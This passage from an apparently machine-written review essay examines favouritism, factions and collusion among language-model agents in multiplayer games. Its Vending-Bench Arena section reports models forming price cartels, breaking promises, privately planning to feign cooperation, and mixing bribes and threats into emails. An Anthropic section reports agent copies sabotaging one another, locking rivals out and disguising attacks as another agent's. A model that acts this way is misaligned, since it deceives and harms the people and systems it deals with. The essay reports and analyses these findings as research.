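American contestants behaved similarly. Antonovics, Arcidiacono and Walsh (2003), in *Games and Discrimination*, analysed 28 episodes of a weekly version of the show and 75 of a daily one. As the game went on, a poor score did less to raise a player's chance of being voted off, but the strongest player was never more likely to be voted off than the weakest.

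They also asked whether votes depended on sex or race after accounting for performance. In the first round, women were more likely to vote against men than against other women. For an episode of the daily version with three men and three women, all white and equally good at answering, they estimate that a woman has a 23% chance of voting against any particular man and a 15% chance for any particular woman. The pattern appeared in both versions of the show. Men did not favour their own sex in that round, and white contestants did not discriminate against Black ones.

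Antonovics and colleagues conclude that the women probably preferred to play with other women. Men and women had almost identical scores in the early rounds, so a real difference in ability could not explain the votes. A mistaken belief that men were worse is harder to rule out. In 13 episodes, all the contestants had the same occupation and so presumably knew more about each other's abilities. The women in those episodes were no less likely to vote against men, but the sample was too small to settle the question. Antonovics and colleagues also tested whether the women were voting together and rejected that explanation.

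*Testing Theories of Discrimination* (Levitt, 2003) compares early and late votes to distinguish dislike of a group from a belief that its members are weak. Contestants who believe a group is weak should vote against its members early and spare them later, when weak opponents become desirable, while contestants who dislike the group should vote against it throughout. Levitt found some evidence that players regarded Hispanic contestants as weak and disliked older ones, but little sign of discrimination against women or Black contestants.

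Antonovics and colleagues object that this test depends on a reversal that does not appear in their data, where the strongest player was never the most likely to be voted out. Acting on a dislike also becomes more expensive as the final approaches, so hostile votes could become rarer even if the dislike remained. Because Levitt counted all the votes against each group together, opposite biases among different voters could cancel out.

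Selection makes the later rounds hard to interpret under either approach. If women vote out weaker men first, the surviving men will be better than average, and later votes against them could be a reaction to their sex or to their ability. Antonovics and colleagues therefore put most weight on the first round. But a first-round vote barely affects a contestant's own chance of reaching the final, so it shows what people do when favouritism puts little at risk for them, and is much weaker evidence of what they would give up to help or harm a particular rival.

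## Language models that are told or can guess who they face

Del Giudice and colleagues gave language models a chance to favour some group members over others when they had little to lose by it. They put 9, 12 or 25 models in a group with a shared task and varied only what each model read about the identity of the others.

### Two games without rivals

The models came from up to five families: Gemma, GPT-OSS, Nemotron, Qwen and GLM. Some groups had equal numbers of models from each family, and others had more models from one family than from any other.

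In each round of Leader Election, every agent votes for one agent, possibly itself, and sends its vote and a short message to two others of its choice. The group succeeds if one candidate gets at least 75% of the votes within 20 rounds.

In Exclusion, every agent votes to remove another agent, and a removal requires about two thirds of the votes. The group succeeds once the number of survivors is down to the size of its smallest family. A group of nine split evenly into three families, for example, must get down to three survivors. Groups of 25 have 30 rounds to succeed, and smaller groups have 20.

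Each group played under one of these conditions:

- No labels: agents see each other only as numbers, such as "agent 3".
- True labels: each agent reads its own family and everyone else's.
- Shuffled labels: each agent reads a false family for itself, and the others appear under false families too.
- Colour labels: teal, coral, silver, violet and maroon replace the family names, either matching the true families or shuffled.

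### How to measure a faction

Factionalism occurs when a group of agents splits into clusters that follow their identity labels. Del Giudice and colleagues look for it by tracking whose votes the agents copy. If agent 1 sends its vote to agent 2 in four rounds, and agent 2 votes the same way in the following round three of those four times, the link from agent 1 to agent 2 has a weight of 3/4. The links between all the agents form the agreement graph.

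A standard clustering algorithm then groups agents that often matched each other's votes. It uses the number of matches, which is three in this example, and has no information about labels. The last step is to compare the clusters with the labels, using a score called adjusted mutual information:

AMI = (I − E)/(H − E).

Here, I measures how much an agent's cluster reveals about its label, E is the average of I for random clusters of the same sizes, and H is the value of I when the cluster reveals the label completely. A perfect match scores 1, and random clusters score 0 on average.

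For example, take nine agents, three each of teal, coral and silver. Suppose the algorithm finds one cluster with two teals and a coral, one with two corals and a teal, and one with all three silvers. Because every label and every cluster has three members, I is the sum of (n/9) ln n over each combination of label and cluster that contains n agents:

I = 2 × (2/9) ln 2 + (3/9) ln 3 = 0.674.

H is ln 3, or 1.099, and E is 0.336, so the score is 0.338/0.763, or 0.44. Swapping one pair of agents lowered the score from 1 to 0.44, so even a moderate score can mean a fairly clear split.

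Del Giudice and colleagues call a group factional only if agents also agree more with their own label than with others and both measures pass statistical tests.

### Clusters that follow false names

They ran 50 games in each setting. Factions appeared in all 24 settings with true or shuffled family labels, and in none of the 12 without labels. The table shows the range of scores across group sizes:

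| Labels shown | Clusters compared with | Leader Election | Exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | True families | 0.02–0.08 | 0.02–0.08 |
| True families | True families | 0.24–0.53 | 0.55–0.76 |
| Shuffled families | Labels shown | 0.18–0.35 | 0.55–0.69 |
| Shuffled families | True families | 0.04–0.18 | 0.03–0.29 |
| Shuffled colours | Labels shown | 0.18–0.31 | 0.72–0.95 |

When the labels were false, the clusters still followed them. The highest scores for true families in the fourth row come from uneven groups of nine, where the shuffling had to give every member of one family the same false label. Reputation can't fully explain the clusters either, because colours have no reputation, yet they divided the groups in Exclusion even more sharply than family names did.

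The models generally could not tell when a label misstated their model family. Without a label, they named their own family correctly in only 35% of answers. When given a false label, they repeated it in 78% of answers and named their true family in 11%.

Groups with labels also did worse at their task:

| Game | Agents | Success with no labels | True labels | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
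| Leader Election | 9 | 100% | 96% | 97% |
| | 12 | 99% | 86% | 96% |
| | 25 | 99% | 84% | 85% |
| Exclusion | 9 | 100% | 89% | 95% |
| | 12 | 82.5% | 50% | 57.5% |
| | 25 | 8% | 0% | 0% |

Across the first five rows, true labels lowered the average success rate from 96% to 81%. More than two fifths of that drop came from Exclusion with 12 agents. Groups of nine had little trouble electing a leader under any condition. Labelled groups also took about 30% more rounds on average and generated 55% more text.

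In a third task, groups discussed difficult multiple-choice science questions and elected a leader, whose answer became the group's. True labels lowered the share of correct answers from 82% to 75% in groups of nine and from 72% to 64% in groups of 12. In one game, a Qwen model had the right answer but voted for another Qwen model that had a wrong one, writing that Qwen models are usually reliable. A round later it adopted the wrong answer, and the group then elected the other model and submitted that answer.

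### Could they recognise each other's writing?

Agents from the same family might also identify each other by how they write. To test this, Del Giudice and colleagues calculated the probability of each message under each agent's own model. Messages from the same family were slightly more probable, by at most 0.07 nats (units of log-probability) per character, which makes each character about 7% more likely.

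This gap was present without labels and still followed the true families when the labels were shuffled, so it can't explain clusters that appear only with labels and follow false labels. A second calculation measured the probability an agent's model gave to the vote a peer had just cast, given everything the agent had read. In this calculation, the gap was very small without labels, grew when labels were shown, and followed the false labels when they were shuffled.

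The small stylistic gap is less convincing by itself, because 0.07 nats per character adds up to 14 nats over a 200-character message, which could help identify the author if the difference is consistent. The unlabelled groups are better evidence, since they had the same clue and did not sort themselves by family.

### A preference or a signpost

These games are closer to a test of identity preference, the fourth of the possible motives for an attack or a favour. They don't show kingmaking for gain, because no agent could raise its own chance of winning by helping one candidate over another. The agents had no strong or weak rivals to choose between, and the whole group succeeded or failed together.

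Some of the messages read like factional politics. In one game with shuffled labels, a Qwen model labelled as GPT wrote that supporting a Qwen candidate "weakens our collective influence". An agent with three votes received a message saying that it held the balance between two camps.

However, the agents may have followed the labels because they expected others to do so, rather than out of any attachment. The same was possible in Tremewan's experiment, which grouped participants by their taste in paintings. An agent that can write to only two others needs some way to choose them, and a shared label is an obvious one.

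Two features of Exclusion could encourage factions. In an evenly divided group, the target number of survivors equals the size of one family. Agents also learn from the instructions that they win if few enough remain, but not whether a removed agent shares the win, so an agent that takes removal as a loss has a reason to look for allies. Leader Election provides cleaner evidence because it has neither feature and still produced factions, though weaker ones.

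Each labelled agent also read its own label. Since the models were so bad at naming their own family, labelling only the other agents might have had much less effect, but Del Giudice and colleagues didn't test this.

### Told how similar the other player is

An agent can also learn how similar another agent is to it without learning who the other is. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) gave nine models a score between 0% and 100% for their similarity to their opponent before a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma.

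Suppose that two players get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Defecting is then better whatever the other player does. But suppose both are about to defect, and one considers cooperating instead. If the other would make the same change with probability b, the expected payoff from cooperating is

2b + 0(1 − b) = 2b.

When b is above 1/2, this is more than the payoff of 1 from mutual defection. The argument is controversial because one player's choice doesn't cause the other's. Some philosophers hold that a player should treat its choice as evidence of what a similar player will do, and others hold that only the effects of the choice matter.

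When the prompt did not mention similarity, every model except the oldest, GPT-4o, defected almost every time. The scores changed that for most of them:

| Model | Cooperation as the similarity score rises |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B | None at 0%, rising to full cooperation at a score somewhere between 60% and 80% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Peaks at 70% of games at a score of 80%, then falls to none |
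| GPT-5.4 mini | None at any score |
| GPT-4o | Mixed at every score, rising slowly |

Each model gave only ten answers at each score, so the exact turning points are uncertain, but the differences between models are large. GPT-5.4 mini tended to treat the other player as a separate decision-maker whose choice it could not influence, which makes defecting the better move even at a score of 100%.

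Models that cooperate in this way need not like similar agents. Kundu and colleagues had another model classify the written reasoning and found that self-interest was important to every model, while concern for the players' joint welfare was mostly absent. The models used the argument above more often in their explanations as the score rose. Kundu and colleagues also cite Za, Panos and Cuheln, who found that cooperation depended on whether a model expected the other to reason the same way, not on whether the two were the same model.

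The models tended to respond to the score even when it was meaningless, as they did with false family names. In some tests, Kundu and colleagues told them that the score came from comparing random die rolls or coin tosses, which have no bearing on how anyone will play. Only DeepSeek and Gemma treated such scores mainly as noise, and even they cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when the score was 100%. Gemini, Grok and Qwen sometimes cooperated when told that a score existed but was unavailable.

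Cooperation fell in games with more than two players, although Kundu and colleagues' theory puts the threshold at one half in their group game too. They warn that similar agents might collude against third parties, but their games had no third party for two similar players to exploit.

### Told that the other player is a copy

In Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, telling a model that it faced an identical copy of itself made little difference. They asked 16 models and 301 people open questions, such as to name any city in the world. Some had only to give a valid answer, some earned a reward for matching another player's answer, and the rest earned one for differing. The table shows how often two players gave the same answer:

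| Task | People | Two copies of one model | Pairs drawn from all 16 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any valid answer | 14% | 58% | 36% |
| Match the other player | 31% | 72% | 52% |
| Differ from the other player | 4% | 27% | 8% |

In these tests, the instructions described the other player as "another LLM" (large language model). When they described it as an identical copy instead, copies rewarded for matching gave the same answer 1.7 percentage points more often, and copies rewarded for differing did so 2 points less often. The models' written reasoning changed much more than their answers did. They wrote more about copies and about choosing at random.

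When copies of the same model had to give different answers, copies of Gemma 3 27B gave the same answer 93% of the time, compared with 11% for copies of DeepSeek-R1. The models could list plenty of other answers when asked, so the repetition was not due to an inability to think of alternatives.

These results matter for detecting favouritism. Two copies of a model in a contest of three might attack the same rival simply because they respond to the same situation in the same way. They would look like allies even if neither had recognised the other.

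Identity had a large effect in Leader Election and a small one here, and one likely reason is that a player with a single partner has nobody to choose between. In Leader Election, every agent had to decide which of many others to write to and whose vote to follow, and a label gave it a basis for both decisions.

### Recognising a model by its text

Researchers reported in 2024 that some models could recognise their own writing. According to *From Implicit to Explicit* (2025), Panickssery and colleagues found this with article summaries, without special training, and Laine and colleagues found it in larger models with a harder task, continuing a text. Panickssery and colleagues also linked the ability to models' tendency to rate their own text more highly. Wataoka and colleagues later suggested a simpler explanation for that tendency, that models favour text they find predictable, whoever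 wrote it.

*Know Thyself?* (2025) casts much more doubt on models' ability to tell who wrote a text. It asked ten models whether they had written a given text, and most scored below 90%. A model could score 90% by always answering "no" if only one text in ten were its own. When the models had to say which of the ten had written a text, they did little better than chance.

Part of the disagreement comes from differences in task difficulty, since telling one's own text from a person's is easier than picking one model out of ten. An outside program with access to a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it reads, can also detect something that the model's answers may not reveal. *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) trained a simple classifier on these activations, and it separated a model's own summaries from human ones well, even when they were very short. But distinguishing machine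 text from human text would not help an agent tell one rival model from another.

Kundu and colleagues found another sign that models are poor judges of who resembles them. They had five models read one another's answers and explanations and estimate how similar the others were to them. The estimates stayed high even on a set of very hard questions where the models' answers agreed much less. They also depended more on which model was judging than on which model it judged.

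### Recognising a way of playing

An opponent's moves can also reveal what kind of player it is. In *SAGE*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a language model play against opponents with six distinct styles in each of three two-player games. After every game, a separate statistical procedure compared the opponent's moves with profiles of the six styles and gave the model a probability for each.

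In Goofspiel, a bidding game, the procedure identified every style correctly within ten games. In a simplified form of poker, it mistook a "Maniac", who bets wildly, for a player who is merely loose and aggressive. The model still won a lot from the Maniac because a similar response works against both. In Liar's Dice, the procedure misidentified two styles, and mistaking a cautious player for a random one reduced the model's winnings. When Chen and colleagues removed the style estimates, the model's average result fell by 0.97 points per game in Goofspiel but by much less in the other two games.

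In this system, the procedure recognised the opponents and passed the result to the model in its prompt. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* similarly uses a classifier outside the game to identify the players' strategies. Models left to reason on their own were erratic. Chen and colleagues found that a model's estimate of the probability of an opponent's next move could range from 10% to 90% in the same situation.

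*Readable Minds* (2026) let poker agents keep written notes on their opponents. In 55.4% of 56 cases, the notes were right about the direction in which an opponent's play was unusual, a rate not significantly better than chance. More emphatic notes tended to describe opponents whose play was more unusual, so the agents could detect unusual play to some extent, but they often described it incorrectly.

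In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a "grim" player cooperates until the other player defects once, then defects forever, so before that first defection it behaves exactly like a player who always cooperates. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) measured the probability that a model assigned to its opponent's true type as it reasoned. Against a grim player, the average stayed between 0.18 and 0.29 throughout the game, while the probability of defecting rose from 0.63 to 0.93.

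Good play doesn't prove that a model has identified its opponent. *Beyond Successful Play* (2026) describes two ways to train a small model on the same games against six types of opponent. The training data contain either only the best reply to each move, or that reply along with the opponent's type and next move. A model trained the first way could play well without representing the opponent's type. Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025), in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, found that models changed their play after an opponent switched strategy halfway through a game, but a player can do that just by reacting to recent moves. Their comparison with people is of little use because it involved only ten participants and the paper gives contradictory accounts of who adapted faster.

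Even an explicit profile of an opponent may add little. In *How Behavioral Structure Shapes Agent Strategy in Language-Based Economic Games*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) sorted opponents in bargaining, negotiation and persuasion games into profiles such as "collaborative" or "coercive". They then tested whether an agent did better when it was also told how the opponent was carrying out its strategy. Over 334 live games of each kind, the agent's average score rose by 2.5 percentile points in bargaining, 1.9 in negotiation and 5.9 in persuasion, but all three results are compatible with no effect.

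Recognising a type of play is also different from recognising a particular model. Chen and colleagues used their procedure to classify other game-playing programs. Three of them often looked like bluffers in Liar's Dice, but one of the three, Suspicion-Agent, looked almost entirely like a random player in Goofspiel. An agent that learned to attack bluffers in Liar's Dice would attack all three, and it could fail to recognise any of them in the next game.

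### What withholding labels achieved

In Del Giudice and colleagues' groups, the prompt identified the agents by label. The agents favoured their own label even though the instructions neither asked them to nor rewarded them for it. There is little sign that they worked out one another's families on their own. No message named a family in the unlabelled 12-agent versions of the two main games, and the clusters in unlabelled groups had almost nothing to do with the true families.

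Withholding labels therefore removed the factions along family lines, and average success was 96% instead of 81%. The agents could still recognize each other by number, but they had no category that several of them shared. The measure can't rule out clusters along other lines, such as among agents who contacted each other early on, though any such clusters did less damage to the group's work.

Del Giudice and colleagues recommend telling agents only what the task requires them to know about one another's abilities. The program that coordinates them can keep the model names for assigning work and later audits. *When Identity Skews Debate* (2025) similarly removes the labels in debates between models that show which earlier answer was an agent's own and which was a peer's. In its examples, agents that saw the labels sometimes gave up a correct conclusion to defer to a peer, while agents that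 didn't see them paid more attention to the arguments.

Even without labels, agents in a competition could recognise rivals by seat or style. Del Giudice and colleagues tested only open-weight models, most with between 20 and 35 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The strongest models may be better at recognising a relative from a few messages, in which case withholding labels would protect less than it did in these groups.

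## Language models in open competition

Language models can respond to a rival's strength or past behaviour even without knowing its name. They have many chances to do so in Vending-Bench Arena, a test by the company Andon Labs in which models run competing businesses for a simulated year and know their rivals only by pseudonyms.

### Vending machines on the same street

The Arena is based on Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, which tests one model at a time. The model starts with $500 and a vending machine in San Francisco. It finds suppliers, negotiates by email, sets prices and deals with complaints. It pays $2 a day for the machine, and the test ends early if the model fails to pay for more than ten days in a row. Its score is its bank balance after a year.

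In the Arena, several models run machines at the same location. They can email and trade with each other, but Andon Labs scores each one separately. A model in last place can still improve its result by selling one more drink, so no model is a kingmaker in the strict sense. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) describes the models' mission as making more money than the others. That goal would give a model another reason to attack a close competitor.

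In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 from Anthropic, GPT-5.6 Sol from OpenAI and Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot competed in the Arena under human names. *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026) reports that the models knew their rivals were also AI models, but not which model had which name. They could complain to "management", which always replied that it had received the report and might or might not act on it, but never acted.

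### The $11,182 came from the solo test

TechRepublic, Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) and Miranda's *Una IA gestionó un negocio sin supervisión humana y eligió mentir, amenazar* (2026) report that Opus 5 reached a record average balance of $11,182 in the contest. But Andon Labs' leaderboard for the solo test lists Opus 5 at $11,181.87, and Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) also gives the figure as a solo result.

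Opus 5 came second in the contest. The July balances in the table below come from TechFeed's summary of a RuntimeWire article. TechRepublic also reports that Sol won, even though Sol paid customers $655 in refunds over six Arena games and Opus 5 paid only $8.54.

| Round | Model | Average solo balance | Arena balance | Arena as share of solo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | about $7,400 | 77% |
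| | Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | about $7,000 | 63% |
| | Kimi K3 | outside the top ten | about $3,200 | |
| September | GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 | 73% |
| | Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 | 88% |
| | Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 | 75% |

In each round, the model with the highest solo balance kept the smallest share of it in the Arena, among the models with both figures. Attacks on the strongest competitor would have this effect, but so would a shortage of customers, because a model that sells a lot when alone has more sales to lose. The differences are also uncertain. Andon Labs gives a margin of about $2,100 either way for Opus 5's solo average, and the September round had only four games. GPT-6 Sol won three of them, which a model no better than its rivals would do about one time in nine.

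### Who broke the price agreements

All three models in the July round were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle when Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15. Sol cut its own price to $2.14 as soon as the others agreed (Reece, 2026, citing TechCrunch).

Each seller has an incentive to undercut the agreed price of $2.15. Suppose customers always buy the cheapest drink, and the three sellers share them equally when their prices match. At $2.15, a seller earns 65 cents from a third of the customers, or about 22 cents per customer on the street. If it drops to $2.14 while its rivals stay at $2.15, it earns 64 cents from every customer. If they match the new price the next day, it then earns only a third of a cent less per customer than under the agreement, so it would take about four months to lose what it gained on the first day.

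Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. It accused Sol of manipulation but told Sol it would not report this to management, because undercutting was competition rather than fraud. When Opus 5 matched the $2.14 price, Sol complained to management and asked it to fine or disqualify Opus 5.

Opus 5 later suggested that each model sell different products. Sol wanted minimum prices instead, and Opus 5 refused because it recognised that this would violate the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels. But it then offered Sol a truce on prices. In its private reasoning, it planned to appear cooperative while continuing to cut prices on the most profitable products. Sol rejected the offer and reported Opus 5 again.

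Across all the games, Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, Sol broke two and Kimi broke one. Opus 5 was not necessarily the least reliable partner, because a model that makes more agreements has more to break. Andon Labs found that Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its Arena games.

### How Kimi ended up last

Kimi finished with less than half the balance of either rival. In one game, Kimi and Opus 5 agreed on prices, and Opus 5 promised to keep to the agreement all year. Sol refused to join and set its prices below theirs. Miranda reports that Opus 5 broke its promise after 12 days and waited a week to tell Kimi, so Kimi was losing customers to both Opus 5 and Sol.

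Sol and Opus 5 each had a reason to cut prices even if Kimi's weakness played no part in its decision, though the result could look like two strong models ganging up on a weak one. A price cut affects every other seller of the same product, so Sol could hurt Kimi without singling it out. Opus 5 could win back customers by matching Sol, and keeping quiet delayed any response from Kimi.

Kimi was also the only partner Opus 5 had in that game's agreement, because Sol had refused. A model can only break an agreement with a model that accepted one, so if weaker models accept agreements more readily, they will suffer more broken promises even when no one targets them for being weak. The totals for broken agreements cannot test this because they show only which models broke them.

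Sol's complaints were more precisely aimed, since a fine or disqualification would have hurt only Opus 5. Opus 5 sold products wholesale to its rivals, offering discounts if they followed its retail prices, and mixed bribes and threats into its emails. Sol repeatedly reported this to management. Opus 5 was both the stronger rival and the more aggressive one, so Sol could have been responding to its strength, its past conduct or both.

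They are unlikely to have reflected a preference for particular companies or models, because the pseudonyms hid each player's company and model, although a model might have guessed these from the emails. The pseudonyms still let a model remember, within a game, who had broken an agreement.

Сизов quotes Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, who acknowledges that the models knew they were in a simulation and that this may have affected their behaviour. Petersson doesn't find this reassuring, because it is unclear whether models can reliably distinguish a simulation from real business.

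### Different models, different habits

Some models have been much more willing to join cartels than others. In February 2026, according to Claude World, Claude Opus 4.6 recruited all three of its rivals into an agreement to charge $2.50 for standard items and $3 for water. The agreement included GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro as well as another Claude model. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found in May that Claude Opus 4.8 still joined cartels, but less often than earlier models.

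Claude Fable 5 then competed against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and was the only one of the three to initiate price collusion. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* also describes the model's plan to turn a competitor into a wholesale customer, "locking him into a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain". Supplying a struggling rival would earn the supplier a profit and give it influence over the rival's prices, but would look generous to an observer who saw only the deliveries.

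None of the models in the September round colluded. Opus 5.5 considered and rejected collusion about thirty times. Grok 4.7 still lied to rivals, and all three models deceived suppliers. A model's dealings with competitors can therefore change while it remains just as willing to deceive others.

The Arena was not designed to separate the possible reasons for targeting a player. Swapping two players' pseudonyms halfway through a game, while still showing accurate balances, would help to distinguish a grudge against a player from a response to that player's strength.

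### Pricing with three to eight sellers

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a simpler market with equal competitors. Three to eight agents sold the same product in a Bertrand pricing game, where sellers compete on price and buyers prefer the cheapest. Every agent paid the same wholesale price and tried to maximise its own profit.

When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately. In the first round, one pointed out that a price war would hurt everyone's margins and offered to coordinate who would cover which niches. By the third round, the agents had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

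A standard calculation shows when such an agreement can last. Let m be the profit from the whole market at the agreed price, shared equally among n sellers. A seller who keeps the agreement earns m/n in every round. One who undercuts slightly earns almost m once, and nothing afterwards if the others respond by selling at cost for good. With a discount factor of d, keeping the agreement pays when

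m/(n(1 − d)) ≥ m, or d ≥ 1 − 1/n.

The threshold is about 0.67 with three sellers and 0.88 with eight, because each seller has a smaller share in the larger group and so gains more by taking the whole market. The calculation assumes no known last round. If there is one, sellers have no future profit to protect in that round, so the agreement can fail then and, because sellers expect this, in earlier rounds too.

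In a market with three or more sellers, this punishment also hurts those who kept the agreement. If the sellers divide products or niches among themselves, they can punish a cheat by cutting prices only in that seller's product or niche. The same arrangement would let them attack the strongest seller or spare a favourite, which they can't do by cutting the price of something everyone sells.

Anthropic's agents continued to collude when they could not exchange messages. They watched a public board of listings and matched prices to the penny. The clearer sign of collusion is that prices stay well above the wholesale price even though any seller could undercut the others and take their customers. Matching prices alone do not prove collusion, because strong competition can also lead sellers to the same price, close to cost.

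Similar agents may also choose the same price without responding to each other. In another Anthropic experiment, agents playing the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with communication all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time.

### Three copies with conflicting instructions

Anthropic also studied a contest in which the agents could interfere with each other directly. Three copies of one model had access to the same computer system, and each was told to rewrite the same program in a different programming language. At first, none had information about the others. Each episode lasted up to four hours, and Anthropic ran 120 for each Claude model it tested.

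The agents quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They undid each other's work, blocked access to the system and tried to protect their own changes. Some disguised their actions as another agent's. With only two agents, the victim of a disguised attack would still know who was responsible, but with three it could retaliate against the wrong one.

Anthropic classified the ending of each episode:

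- Force: one agent locked the others out.
- Passivity: all but one agent refused to continue the fight.
- Truce: all three agreed to stand down or settle the dispute in some other way.
- Not settled: the conflict continued until time ran out.

Mythos 5 ended 98% of its episodes in a truce. Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models usually settled within two hours. Most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or did not settle, leaving dozens of conflicts unresolved.

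Anthropic found that Mythos models often locked out their rivals before resolving the conflict productively, so a high rate of truces doesn't mean that there was little sabotage. In some episodes with Mythos 5 and an earlier version, Mythos Preview, one agent won by force and then reversed what it had done. Agents that made peace often apologised, removed their harmful changes and asked a person to decide.

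These episodes are good evidence that agents with conflicting goals can sabotage each other without being instructed to. They do not show whether agents favour weaker rivals, because all three agents were copies of the same model with the same abilities. One agent could temporarily gain an advantage, but the published outcomes do not distinguish attacks on that agent from attacks on the other rival. The agents could also often act against both rivals at once. For example, one Mythos Preview agent considered removing both rivals' access, then noted that this would be "very aggressive, potentially harmful to real colleagues".

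In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents agreed to hold a performance contest among the three languages. The agent assigned Rust looked for tests that the others would regard as neutral but that Rust would probably win. The other two lost and gave up their assignments, though nobody had told them to accept the result. An agent that expected its own language to lose such a contest could act as a kingmaker without sabotaging anyone, because its vote on how to measure performance could decide which of the other two won.

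### Learning who is unreliable

Remembering past conduct helps an agent only if it can attribute that conduct to the right competitor. Anthropic tested a related skill by giving an agent reports from four scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. The agent made ten to fifteen decisions, such as which route to take, without warning that a scout might be unreliable. The scouts' reports overlapped, so the agent could identify the liar by noticing contradictions.

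Having several sources makes it possible to identify a liar. If two scouts disagree, either could be lying, but a scout contradicted by two others is probably the liar. Anthropic compared the models with a policy that believes every scout and one that ignores the liar as soon as it can be identified this way. As the liar became more dishonest, Mythos 5 kept choosing correctly about 85% of the time, while the accuracy of the Sonnet models fell to about 62%.

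Newer models generally did better, which suggests that competitors may get better at recognising each other by their conduct even when their names are hidden. But the scouts followed a script and had nothing at stake. A rival in a real contest could behave honestly until lying became useful, or make someone else look dishonest.

### Building false trust in Clocktower

That kind of deception is common in Blood on the Clocktower, a game in which a small evil team hides among the good players. Evil players know who their teammates are, but good players do not know which side anyone else is on. Everyone votes during the day on whom to execute, and the Demon, who leads the evil team, secretly kills a player each night. The good team wins if it executes the Demon in time.

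*The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win* (Patel, 2026) describes 386 games between language models. Copies of one model played the whole good team, and copies of another played the whole evil team. The records include public statements, private messages and some of the players' private reasoning, so readers can compare what a player did with why it did it.

In one game, GPT-6 Astra played the evil team. The Demon claimed to have a good character's power to identify suspects, and one of its teammates suggested that the Demon accuse him. The good players executed the teammate and then learned that he had been evil. They didn't know that the evil team had staged the accusation, so they took it as proof that the Demon was honest, and the Demon survived to win the game for its team.

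Opus 5.5 used a different trick when playing an evil player who would become the new Demon if the old one died. It joined the vote to execute the Demon and persuaded the group that, if the game continued after his death, they should next execute the Saint, a good player whose execution would immediately give the evil team the win. It was trying to win with its team, although its first vote alone would have looked like an attack on its own leader.

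These games have many players but only two sides. A vote that harms one side helps the other, so there is no third competitor to favour. The games can show how models build trust and disguise their intentions, but not which rival a losing model would choose to help.

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to count how often language models attack the leader in contests with three or more sides. A useful count would record every competitor's standing at the time of each attack and who had attacked whom before. It would also need to compare the results with chance. In a contest of three, a player who is not leading and picks targets at random will attack the leader half the time. When the attacker is in the lead, the count would instead record whether it attacks the player in second place.

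### How attacks on the leader distort ratings

Having only two sides makes Patel's results easier to turn into ratings. The Elo system, which chess players also use, converts a difference of D rating points into a chance of winning:

1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)).

GPT-6 Astra led Claude Opus 4.6 by about 430 points, so it should win about 92% of games between them.

A common way to extend Elo ratings to several players is to give each player a strength of 10^(R/400), where R is its rating, and assume that its chance of winning is its strength divided by the sum of all the players' strengths. If one player is twice as likely to win as another, it should then stay twice as likely whoever else is playing, but this doesn't hold when players attack the leader.

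In a random truel, three players duel and a randomly chosen survivor shoots on each turn. Suppose three models, A, B and C, play with hit rates of 1, 0.8 and 0.6. In two-player duels, A beats both others and B beats C. If they choose targets at random in the truel, A wins 42% of the time, B 33% and C 25%. These chances are proportional to their hit rates, so ratings from the truel agree with those from the duels.

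If everyone instead aims at the stronger rival, A wins only 26% of the time, while B wins 33% and C wins 41%. Ratings based on these games reverse the order of the three models, even though each shoots as accurately as before.

Now replace A with a weak model, D, that hits only 10% of the time. B becomes the strongest player and the common target, but D is so weak that B still wins most often:

| Game | B wins | C wins | B's rating minus C's |
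|---|---|---|---|
| B against C | 57.1% | 42.9% | +50 |
| With A, random targets | 33.3% | 25.0% | +50 |
| With A, everyone aims at the stronger rival | 33.3% | 40.6% | −34 |
| With D, everyone aims at the stronger rival | 47.4% | 40.0% | +30 |

B therefore ranks below C when A is in the game and above C when D is. Playing many games with random line-ups doesn't solve this, because the average still depends on who is in the pool. If the third player is always either A or D, B wins more games than C overall only when A plays in less than about half of them. A company could change the order of B and C by entering more copies of A.

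Favouritism can change ratings even among equally good players. Suppose all three have the same hit rate, but two are from the same family and always shoot at the outsider first. The outsider's chance of winning falls from a third to a sixth, while each of the other two's rises to five in twelve. This gives each of them a 159-point rating lead over an equally good model. Neither reduces its own chance of winning by sparing the other, because both possible opponents in the final duel are equally strong. If models formed factions around their labels in a rated contest, as Del Giudice and colleagues' models did in group votes, the families with the most entries could gain an advantage.

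The Arena ranks models by money instead of Elo ratings, but its results can depend on the line-up in the same way. The July and September rounds had no model in common, so the difference between GPT-5.6 Sol's $7,400 and GPT-6 Sol's $10,530 may be partly due to their different rivals. Testers could reduce this problem by having the same two models compete alongside different third models and publishing the results for each line-up. If the two models' order changed with the third model, a single rating would be misleading. Records of which rivals each model attacked could help explain the change.

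## Detecting collusion in poker

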